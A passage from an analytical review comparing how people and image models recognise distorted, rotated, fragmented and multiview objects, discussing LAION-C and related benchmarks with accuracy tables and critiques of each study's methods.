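Dropping the distortions that were easy for models makes the test harder for them, so it can't explain why they beat people. The choice of distortion levels might explain a little of their lead. Li and colleagues set the strongest level at the point where either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing. A score averaged over five levels depends on how many of them are too hard for people but not for the best models.

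### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Besides the search, Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. One is a distance between collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Like the similarity measure in the sketch experiments, it compares the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produces from images. If each list had only one number, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* in each collection, the distance would be

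FID = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)².

The full version does the same for the whole list and also compares how the numbers vary together. The distance is 0 if the two collections match in all these respects. It is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C's pictures are unlike typical web images. But FID compares whole collections, and LAION is so large that it could contain thousands of mosaics without much effect on its averages. Photo mosaics are a familiar kind of poster, and glitches are an established style of digital art, so it is safer to call these distortions rare on the web than to say they were never seen in training. Comparing each test image with its nearest neighbour in LAION, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for sketches, would be a better check.

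The other evidence is that the same models do much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues argue that when models solve a test almost perfectly, they are either familiar with its distortions or very skilled, and that a much harder test is probably less familiar. But a distortion can also be hard because it destroys more of the picture. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, tested a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, for which both sets of distortions should be largely new. It scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the *strongest* level and 16.2% with LAION-C's distortions at the *middle* level. LAION-C is therefore much harder even for a model that has seen little of either, so the difference in difficulty is weak evidence about what web-trained models have trained on.

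### People and models compared

Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures in a darkened cabin, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 benchmark, and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The objection that people only got a glance is therefore much weaker here. The students practised on other distortions so that they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test beforehand.

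Each student judged five blocks of 60 pictures with one distortion and then five blocks with another. About six people therefore judged each distortion, and nobody judged all of them. The score of 55.2% for the "best human observer" is an average of six top scores, one for each distortion, from at least three people.

Li and colleagues tested 58 image models, most of them from a public library. They also gave 48,000 of the images to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that accept both pictures and text. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels, where guessing would give 6.25%:

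| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best person for each distortion | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
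| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L, two large vision transformers from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both beat the best person overall by more than 11 points. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people.

EVA-G leads the average person by 38 points on luminance, shapes and stickers (77.2% to 38.8%), but by less than 3 points on mosaic, vertical lines and glitch (57.7% to 55.1%). About 94% of its lead therefore comes from occlusion and lighting. The best person averages 46.5% on luminance, shapes and stickers and 64.0% on the other three distortions. With only six people per distortion, a difference of 3 points may well be due to chance.

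EVA02-L does better on the scrambled pictures. It averages 63.3% on the first three distortions, almost the same as the best person, and it beats the average person on all six. Its lead over the average person on scrambled pictures shows that models don't win only by exploiting gaps between stickers.

The split is even clearer for the two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o is 4 points behind the average person on the first three distortions, and Gemini is 16 points behind, but both are far ahead on the others. When GPT-4o got a sticker picture wrong, it typically named something on the stickers instead of the object behind them. Both models also described details that were not there. For example, Gemini classified a fish in the weakest mosaic as a dog and mentioned the dog's head and front legs.

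Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers do well on the checkerboard because they process the picture in patches and can extract information from light and dark areas separately. Their other scores don't fit this explanation well. The checkerboard's cells are 16 pixels wide, the same size as the patches in some of the transformers, yet those models score only about 70%. A transformer with 14-pixel patches, which straddle the cells, gets 98.6%. The largest CNN, which has no attention between patches, gets 77.4%, well above the best person.

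### Whether the pictures are solvable

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To test this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer, ViT-H, and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions applied. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
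|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| After | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 |

Most of the pictures are therefore solvable in principle. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0% on the strongest vertical lines, though accuracy on the strongest mosaic reached only 47.7%. As Li and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people wouldn't use, so its scores don't show what a person could achieve with practice.

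The experiment also suggests how familiarity with a distortion would affect scores. If EVA-G had trained on many pictures with vertical lines, it would probably have scored closer to 94% than to its actual 54%. The luminance checkerboard is the exception, because EVA-G's 97.2% is already about as good as ViT-H's score after fine-tuning. For the best networks, this distortion is therefore either not very unfamiliar or not very hard.

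The paper's results for shapes and stickers are inconsistent, and it doesn't explain why. The paper also lists ViT-H's accuracy at each of the five levels. Before fine-tuning, the averages of these figures match the table above for the other four distortions, but not for shapes (12.3% instead of 64.4%) or stickers (45.4% instead of 24.6%). Swapping the two rows would not make them match. One set of figures must be wrong or come from a different version of the images.

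These two distortions are among those where the models lead people by the most. On the other four, EVA-G averages 67.6%, the best person 63.9% and the average person 54.6%. EVA-G is still ahead without the two, but by much less, and now only because of the checkerboard.

### Data, size and architecture

The main table of *LAION-C* has 16 image models with different training histories. They weren't trained for a controlled comparison, but some of them are similar enough to be informative. The second column counts images in the first stage of training, before fine-tuning on labelled ImageNet pictures:

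| Model | Images in pretraining | Input width in pixels | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million | 560 | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-L, OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 224 | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-H, CLIP on LAION | 2 billion | 336 | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP on LAION | 2 billion | 256 | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP on LAION | 2 billion | 384 | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 1.3 million | 224 | 87.4 | 47.7 |
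| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 14 million | 224 | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches, CLIP on LAION | 2 billion | 384 | 85.4 | 36.4 |

Pretraining on more images does not reliably help. The ViT-B trained on the 14 million hand-labelled images of the full ImageNet matches the average person and beats the ViT-B trained on LAION by almost 11 points, even though the LAION model was also fine-tuned on most of the full ImageNet. The LAION model uses larger patches but enlarges each picture first, so its grid is 12 × 12, only slightly coarser than the other model's 14 × 14. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that smaller patches help in some domains and not in others. Enlarging the pictures may also lower accuracy, as it seems to have done for ViT-22B. The training recipe of the 14-million-image model, which relies on strong random alterations to the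 images, may also have helped.

The pattern is similar at larger sizes. ViT-H is bigger than ViT-L and was trained on five times as many images, but it scores half a point lower.

Size seems to matter more. Two versions of BEiT-v2 differ only in size, and the larger one scores 5.5 points higher, or 5.8 without shapes and stickers. Among the CNNs, ConvNeXt-XXL beats ConvNeXt-B by 12.5 points, although ConvNeXt-B was fine-tuned on more labelled images.

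The best comparison of architectures is between ConvNeXt-XXL, a CNN, and ViT-H, a transformer, since both learned from LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs with CLIP's method. The transformer scores 2.5 points higher overall. The CNN scores higher on the scrambled pictures (59.4% to 55.4%), and the transformer scores higher on occlusion and lighting (59.1% to 50.1%). According to Hugging Face's *Model card for convnext_xxlarge.clip_laion2b_soup_ft_in1k*, the CNN's fine-tuning used only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas ViT-H first trained on about 12,000. A difference of 2.5 points is too small to attribute to architecture. But the comparison shows that a CNN can beat the average person on unfamiliar distortions, which no CNN came near doing in 2018.

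The six CNNs in the table that were trained only on ImageNet score between 19% and 33%. They are also older and much smaller than the best models, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to data.

### Training on partly hidden images

EVA-G has the highest score but was pretrained on fewer images than any of the CLIP models. According to *EVA* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the training software hides 40% of the patches in each picture, in blocks. The network learns to predict the list of numbers that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L produces for each hidden patch when it processes the complete picture. EVA-G then trains on the labels of the full ImageNet and finally on those of the 1,000-class version.

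This resembles recognising an object behind shapes or stickers, which Li and colleagues suggest is why some models do so well on these two distortions. Their table allows a rough test because it includes a fine-tuned version of the CLIP model that was EVA-G's teacher. The two models score within 4 points of each other on mosaic, vertical lines, glitch and luminance. EVA-G does much better on the two distortions that hide parts of the object, scoring 81.0% to its teacher's 55.4% on shapes and 53.4% to 22.4% on stickers.

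EVA-G is also larger than its teacher and takes larger images as input. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in their scores, since EVA02-L, which also trained on partly hidden images, is in the same size class as the teacher and beats it by 21 points on shapes and 18 on stickers. BEiT-v2 also trained on partly hidden images and would be a third case, but its scores of 11.8% on shapes and 43.8% on stickers are so similar to the inconsistent figures for ViT-H that they may contain the same error.

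If this explanation is right, hidden objects are only partly unfamiliar to EVA-G. It was trained on pictures with large parts missing, though never on stars and circles, and its best results relative to people are on the distortions most similar to that training.

It is also hard to say how much data a model like EVA-G has used. It was trained on 30 million images, but its targets come from a network trained on 400 million, and the EVA researchers acknowledge that it indirectly benefits from those. The amount is also hard to determine for BEiT-v2-L. Hugging Face's *beitv2_large_patch16_224.in1k_ft_in1k* lists only ImageNet's 1,000-class set as training data for this version, although Li and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned on the full ImageNet too. Hugging Face's *Model card for beitv2_large_patch16_224.in1k_ft_in22k_in1k*, which covers a sister model, shows that its training targets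 also came from a CLIP model. We can't tell from either model how well a network would do if no web images had contributed to its training, even indirectly.

### Reasons to discount the models' lead

Nearly all the strongest image models had a final round of training on ImageNet's labels, and LAION-C's photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. The distortions were new to these models, but they had trained on the same kind of photograph, preparation the students lacked. A fairer test would use photographs from another source. GPT-4o and Gemini offer a partial check, because they answered from a written description of the categories without fine-tuning for the test. GPT-4o beat the average person by 7 points and Gemini by 3, much less than EVA-G's 20. Both chatbots' training data are secret and may well include ImageNet, so they may have had the same advantage.

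Models may also use the background. If blue water is visible between the stickers, "boat" and "fish" are good guesses even if no boat or fish is visible. Li and colleagues think that models probably do this on some of the distortions, because they still classify pictures correctly when hardly any of the object remains, but they did not test it. One could cut the objects out and check whether models still name the right category, or check whether they recognize a boat on a lawn. People can also use the background, so it explains the models' lead only if models use it better than people do. Answers based on the background still count as correct, but models that rely on it may do worse when objects appear in unusual places.

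Comparing the best model with the best person favors the models, because the best model was chosen from 58 and the best person from only about six for each distortion. Testing more people would raise the top human score. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the best of six is typically 1.27 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 58 about 2.3. The best person actually scored 8.2 points above the average, which gives a rough estimate of 62% for the best of 58, still below EVA-G's 67.5%. On the scrambled pictures (mosaic, vertical lines and glitch), however, the same calculation gives about 71%, well above both EVA models. A larger study would therefore probably find that models don't match the best people on scrambled pictures, but it would almost certainly still find them ahead of the average person on the other three distortions.

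### Newer models

There seem to be no published LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are weak evidence of what is possible now, because both models date from 2024 and their successors are much better at most visual tasks.

The available newer scores come from small models. Yang, Chen and Huang used LAION-C to test methods that adjust a network to unlabeled test images as they arrive. The best method raised the accuracy of their ImageNet-trained transformer from 16.2% to 26.3%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the test evidently used many more than 16 categories. Some of the methods scored well below 1%, which would be almost impossible with only 16.

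Other recent tests suggest that even familiar distortions still reduce models' accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 distortions to the pictures in two sets of questions and tests models that process both images and text, such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Strong zoom blur, which is also part of ImageNet-C, was among the most damaging, along with elastic warping and upsampling. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), heavy fog reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, from 54.2% to 15.0%. Fog is common on the web, but the pictures in that experiment were stencil-like shapes, which are uncommon there, so a familiar distortion can apparently do great harm to an unfamiliar kind of picture. Without human scores, neither result shows whether people would do better.

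*DistortBench* (2026) does include people, but asks them to name the distortion rather than the object. The majority answer of several people was right for 65.7% of the pictures, the best model for 61.9%, and the average individual for 60.2%, so people and the best model are close on this task too. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model tested, scored 51.6%.

### Unfamiliar distortions and the "illusion" claim

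The larger CLIP models score between 55% and 58% on LAION-C, well above the average person, even though its distortions can't have been common in their training data. They should have failed if web-trained models did well only on pictures like those in their training data, as the conclusion of Mayilvahanan and colleagues about an illusion suggests. Models also rank similarly on LAION-C and ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) is 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models come in the same order on both. If high scores on ImageNet-C were mostly due to familiarity with blur and noise, they should predict performance on LAION-C's mosaics and checkerboards less well than they do.

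Both findings can be right, because the illusion claim was about drawings and where CLIP's advantage over other models comes from. Models can generalise to new distortions for reasons other than web images, and the table gives no sign that web images provide extra robustness here. The two ViT-B models have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the one trained on LAION does much worse on LAION-C. BEiT-v2-L and ConvNeXt-B are also closely matched on ImageNet, at 87.4% and 87.6%. When shapes and stickers are left out, BEiT-v2-L gets 57.7% on LAION-C, while ConvNeXt-B, which was trained on 2 billion LAION images, gets 45.0%.

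This evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of models, which differ in architecture and input size, and because BEiT-v2-L's training relied partly on CLIP. But it agrees with the experiments on drawings, where web data helped with the kinds of picture it contained. Settling the question for distortions would require training the same network on ImageNet and on LAION, bringing both versions to the same ImageNet accuracy, and testing them on LAION-C.

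## Tests of unusual poses, broken outlines and simple visual questions

LAION-C's distortions alter or cover the picture, but the object underneath stays in its usual position. Other researchers test whether models share specific human abilities, such as recognising a chair that has fallen over or filling the gaps in a broken outline. People beat nearly every model on these tests, but on each task at least one model comes close to or matches them. It is hard to say why these models do so well, because the best ones on rotated objects and broken outlines are commercial chatbots whose training data are secret.

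### Networks and rotated objects

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on computer-generated pictures of 17 objects, including a tank, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They turned each object around one of three axes and placed it against a fitting background or a plain grey one. This gave 27,540 pictures with the object at least 11 degrees from upright. They picked objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 named correctly over 90% of the time when upright, so errors at other angles should be due to the pose.

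Every network did worse on the rotated objects, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and an average of 29.5. Rotations of 90 degrees did the most harm. Networks trained only on the 1.3-million-image subset of ImageNet did worst, those trained on the full ImageNet did better, and those trained on 300 million images or more did best. CLIP was the exception, probably because it was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. Architecture and training objective made little difference.

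More images did not always help, though. The large Noisy Student network had the smallest drop, ahead of SWAG, which Facebook trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, twelve times as many as Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training randomly rotates and shears the images, while SWAG's only crops and flips them. A smaller Noisy Student network, with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images, so a network apparently has to be large to benefit from so many.

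The random rotations may also help to explain the 2021 benchmark, where the best models beat people on rotated pictures. That test rotates the whole photograph, and Noisy Student is very robust to this. It is less robust when only the object rotates and the background stays upright, or when the object turns in depth to show its other sides. Training on altered images can't easily fix this, because a program that rotates a flat photograph can't show the back of the object.

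When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects around all three axes and also changed their size, even Noisy Student's accuracy fell to 75%. For most networks, accuracy with both changes was close to the product of the accuracies with each change alone. For example, a network that gets 90% with only the size changed and 80% with only the rotation would be expected to get 72% with both. Tests that change one thing at a time therefore make networks look more reliable than they would be when several things are unusual at once.

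The networks did much better on real photographs. Abbas and Deny tested them on about 10,000 images from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. But the changes of view were milder than in the computer-generated images, because someone who walks around a bench never sees it from below.

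Abbas and Deny did not test people in this experiment. They looked at the networks' mistakes, such as calling a tank a shield, and judged that people would have avoided many of them.

### People and models on rotated objects

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested that judgement with 24 people and 51 objects on a blank background. The researchers rendered 180 random rotations of each object and gave the images to the large Noisy Student network. For each object, they kept an upright view and a rotated view that the network named correctly. They also kept a rotated view that it got wrong for 45 of the objects, as it made no mistakes on the other six.

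People and models chose between two names for each of the 147 pictures. The wrong name was Noisy Student's own wrong answer or, where it had been right, usually its second guess. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise. They later saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took about 2 seconds on average to answer. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing would give 50%:

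| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| SWAG, best of five vision networks | 100 | 70.1 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
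| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people recognise rotated objects as well as upright ones. The accuracy of the five vision networks, which only classify images, fell by over 30 points to 67%, a score that a network could get by recognising a third of the objects and guessing the rest. The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the drop, since the same networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees.

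The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because a network had misclassified them, and the five networks scored 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the others. Noisy Student fails on about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two scores by that failure rate gives roughly 76% for a random selection, still far below human accuracy. This estimate may be too low, because the wrong name was always one that an ImageNet-trained network had rated as plausible, and all five networks had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

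SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did only slightly better than the other four networks, which were trained on at most 14 million. Abbas and Deny had found a much clearer benefit from large training sets. Ollikka and colleagues may have found a smaller benefit partly because the five networks they picked had all done well in the earlier study, which left less room for differences.

### What extra viewing time does

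People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the vision networks, but at 150 milliseconds they were 18 points ahead of the best one. Ollikka and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from the 2021 benchmark's. The first is that a new pose changes the overall structure of the picture, while most of the 2021 distortions change local detail. The second is that the 2021 observers saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. The kind of change seems to matter more for the comparison with vision networks, because people kept most of their lead at 150 milliseconds.

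People still did much better without a time limit, with their error rate on rotated objects falling from 11.6% to 1.1%. This supports the objection that the 2021 benchmark underestimates people, at least on pictures that take effort to work out. But some of the improvement may have come from having seen the pictures before the untimed test, or from being able to read the two names while looking. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier glimpse had little effect, but they didn't test people who hadn't seen the pictures before.

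Researchers don't know what the brain does with the extra time. It may process signals that later visual areas send back to earlier ones. These signals begin after roughly 80 milliseconds, and the flickering noise probably interrupts them, which would fit the large improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. People may also need time to collect enough information from a noisy signal, and with no time limit they can move their eyes over the object. In a 1985 experiment, people took longer to name a drawing the further it was turned from upright, as if they were rotating it in their heads.

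Engineers can give a model something like this extra time, so machine vision need not be limited to a single fixed pass. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a method that searches for a version of the picture that existing models rate as typical, then gives that version to a model such as CLIP to classify. The method covers changes of viewpoint and lighting as well as rotation within the image plane, and needs no special training.

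### Why Gemini came closest

Both Gemini models were about as accurate as people with unlimited time and 8 to 9 points more accurate than people limited to 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest several explanations. A chatbot receives both names before answering and can check each against the picture, as people can. Gemini's training data may have included more rotated objects, or even the test objects themselves, whose 3D models came from a public website.

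Checking the names can't fully explain the chatbots' lead over vision networks. SigLIP only computes how well the picture matches each name, without any reasoning, and it did about as well as GPT-4o. Both Claude models could read the names but still did worse than SWAG. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which is possible because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. The wording of the question also matters somewhat. On the pictures that had fooled Noisy Student, a different wording lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

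There seem to be no published scores on these pictures for 2026 models. A 2024 model already scored within about a point of people, so this evidence doesn't show that the problem is unsolved. But the test is easy, with only 51 objects and two possible answers, and a test with more answers and unpublished objects could still reveal a gap.

### Broken outlines

People can usually recognise an object from an outline with many gaps because they perceive aligned pieces as parts of one contour. Vision scientists call this contour integration. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested it in 50 people and 1,038 models, about half of which the researchers had trained themselves.

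The test images were made from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories such as banana, boot and sewing machine. A program removed the background, found the object's contours and placed small elements along them. In one version the elements are short line segments that follow the contour, and in the other they are round spots, which don't show its direction. The fullest pictures have as many elements as fit without overlapping, and the sparsest have 12% of that number.

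Half of the people saw the line segments and the rest saw the spots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and people then chose one of the 12 categories. They started with the sparsest pictures and ended with complete outlines and colour photographs, so they might have learned the objects as they went. To check this, Lonnqvist and colleagues showed ten other people only the fullest fragmented pictures, the complete outlines and the photographs. These people did as well on the fragments as the first group, so learning probably had little effect.

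Models with ImageNet's labels could classify the pictures directly, as in the 2021 benchmark. The researchers also gave each network a new final layer, trained on 120 fragmented pictures made from ImageNet photographs. This gave the models practice with fragments, which people did not have.

Nearly everyone recognised the complete outlines, and so did most models. For the fragmented pictures, Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted a curve to people's accuracy,

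accuracy = 0.29 × ln(*x*) − 0.51,

where *x* is the percentage of elements present and ln is the natural logarithm. They fitted curves of the same form to the pretrained models. The three curves give these accuracies, where guessing would give 8.3%:

| Elements present | People | Models answering directly | Models with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
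| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

People and models retrained with a new final layer are about equally bad at recognizing the sparsest pictures, but doubling the number of elements adds about 20 points to people's accuracy, compared with 6 for the retrained models and 3 for models answering directly. The paper's introduction describes even the retrained models as barely above chance with 35% of the elements. That seems inconsistent with the curve, which puts their accuracy at four times chance.

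The best models did much better than these averages. Over all conditions, including the complete outlines and photographs, the average person scored 59% and the best retrained model 55%. No ordinary model that answered directly scored above 36%. GPT-4o was the main exception, scoring close to people even though it hadn't been trained on the task. The pictures were unpublished at the time, so it can't have trained on them, though it may well have seen dotted or dashed drawings of other objects.

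### More data or practice with fragments

A model's accuracy correlated strongly with the size of its training set (0.81) and much less with the amount of computation it uses per image (0.33). Architecture mattered little on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues report that models began to approach human accuracy only with about 5 billion training images, and conclude that models can learn contour integration from enough data without any mechanism built for it.

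The correlation is weaker evidence for web-scale pretraining than it seems. The training sets range from about 500 images to 5 billion, and a network trained on 500 images recognizes images poorly in general, so much of the correlation could come from the smallest training sets. The models with the largest training sets also used different kinds of images and different training methods, so the number of images may not be what helped them.

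The researchers tested whether models join up the pieces by subtracting each model's accuracy on spots from its accuracy on line segments. Both versions mark the same contours, but only the segments show which way the contour runs. People did clearly better with segments, as did the models on average. Models trained on more images gained more from segments (a correlation of 0.59), which is good evidence that they use the direction of the pieces as people do. Lonnqvist and colleagues also argue that this ability makes models more robust, because models that gain more from segments do better on the blurred and noisy pictures of ImageNet-C (a correlation of 0.67). But the gain correlates just as strongly with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the link to robustness may only reflect that better models do better on many tasks.

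The researchers tested cause and effect more directly by training small ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of the same images. The networks became better at recognising fragmented objects and slightly worse at ordinary photographs. They also did better with segments than with spots, and relied more on shape than a network that an earlier team had trained specifically to rely on shape. Training on complete outlines had little or no such effect. Similarly, in 2018, training on one kind of noise had hardly helped networks recognise images with another kind.

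No one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest test uses silhouettes, one of the five sets on which people led in 2021. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, on 80 of these silhouettes, and 34 of the models were more accurate than the ten people from the original experiment. Fifteen of the 45 used a simple classifier fitted to other silhouettes, while the other 30 answered in words. Even if all fifteen beat people, so did 19 of the other 30.

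This largely settles the question for silhouettes, though only in comparison with people who had a fifth of a second to look. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so some models may have trained on them. And a silhouette's outline has no gaps, so a model could recognize silhouettes well and still fail to join the fragments of a broken outline.

### Matching an object across viewpoints

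*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and models can tell that two pictures show the same object from different sides. A typical trial has three pictures, two of one object and one of another, and the task is to find the odd one out. Participants don't have to name the objects, many of which are invented shapes with no name. The test therefore measures how well a viewer perceives three-dimensional shape, which may help with naming a rotated chair but is a different ability from naming.

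More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials with about 2,000 sets of pictures. The benchmark rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect result gives 100%:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

People scored 78% on average after correcting for guessing, which means they chose the right picture out of three about 85% of the time. The largest version of DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels, came closest, with 44%. The largest CLIP model scored 33%. MAE, which is trained to fill in missing parts of images, did no better than guessing.

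The models had an advantage over people because, for each set of pictures, the researchers trained a small classifier on similar sets to decide from the model's output whether two pictures show the same object. Increasing model size helped only a little. DINOv2's score rose from 33% to 44% with thirteen times as many parameters. People could take several seconds, and they spent longer on the sets that DINOv2 got wrong. As with rotated objects, they seem to rely on extra time where a single pass fails.

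A model has since matched human accuracy. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a transformer trained on several pictures of the same scene taken from different places. It learns to predict where the camera was, how far away each point is and how reliable its own estimates are. VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

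The researchers tested VGGT without training it on the task. They gave it the pictures in pairs and recorded its confidence for each pair, which should be low when the two pictures show different objects. They then chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

VGGT's first stage is a DINOv2 network, which scored only 28.5% by itself when the researchers directly compared its outputs for the three pictures. The improvement must therefore come from what VGGT adds rather than from a better set of single web images. This is unusual, because most of the results so far point to the kinds of image in the training set. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, though, because VGGT also processes two pictures together while DINOv2 processes each one separately. Three similar models that also train on several views fell short of people, so this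 kind of training is not enough by itself. VGGT doesn't name objects, and the experiment did not test whether the same training would improve recognition of unusual poses.

### Simple questions that current models get wrong

Current chatbots are much more capable than those of 2024 but still make surprising mistakes with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of which include an image. One asks how many of the mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with one question and three close variants in each. The researchers, who work at Google, gave each question to 18 models six times.

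The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter. Each model answers every question six times, and the score for a group of four questions is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions. One mistake among a group's 24 answers lowers its score from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers to the affected question avoid the mistake. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure. A model that was right 97% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly and at random, would get only about 61% (0.97 to the power of 16, since 16 answers have to be right), so the failures must be concentrated in some of the questions.

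Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to sort the wrong answers from all 18 models by cause, and it classified 73% of them as mistakes in visual perception. A second AI model gave almost the same share. The most common perceptual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). On groups of visual questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% by the strict measure, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%.

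These results have little bearing on object recognition. The visual questions are about colours, numbers, positions, text, arrows and charts, and no category in the exam tests object naming. A model has to recognise mugs to count the ones without steam, but a count that is off by one suggests that it did recognise them. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a role in 16% of the failures. These failures are more relevant to recognition, but the typical error is miscounting keys bunched on a ring, not mistaking them for something else. The images are photographs, diagrams, screenshots and pictures from an image generator, with no added distortions and nothing deliberately unusual about them.

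The exam doesn't show that people are better, either. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time on a single try, which is less than the best models manage over all questions. This is even though the selection favoured people, since every question had caused at least one earlier model to fail and at least three of four people had solved the original version. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are over repeated tries and variants. They found that people are most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, while models show the opposite pattern, so people may still be ahead on some of the visual questions.

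Longer reasoning hardly helped models with visual questions. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical questions by the strict measure, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. People recognize rotated objects much better when they have more time, perhaps because they can look again, whereas a model's written reasoning may only use what it has already extracted from the picture.

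Narrower tests show the same weakness with position and direction. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models could usually tell whether an object had turned between two pictures (84.2%). Asked to choose roughly how far it had turned, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Commercial models did better overall but had the same difficulty. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, shown an object before and after a 15-degree turn, correctly identified only one direction of turn, for example answering "right" when the object had turned left. Such mistakes are compatible with Gemini's 97.7% on rotated objects, because naming a chair at an odd angle doesn't require knowing the angle.

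## Whether models make the same mistakes as people

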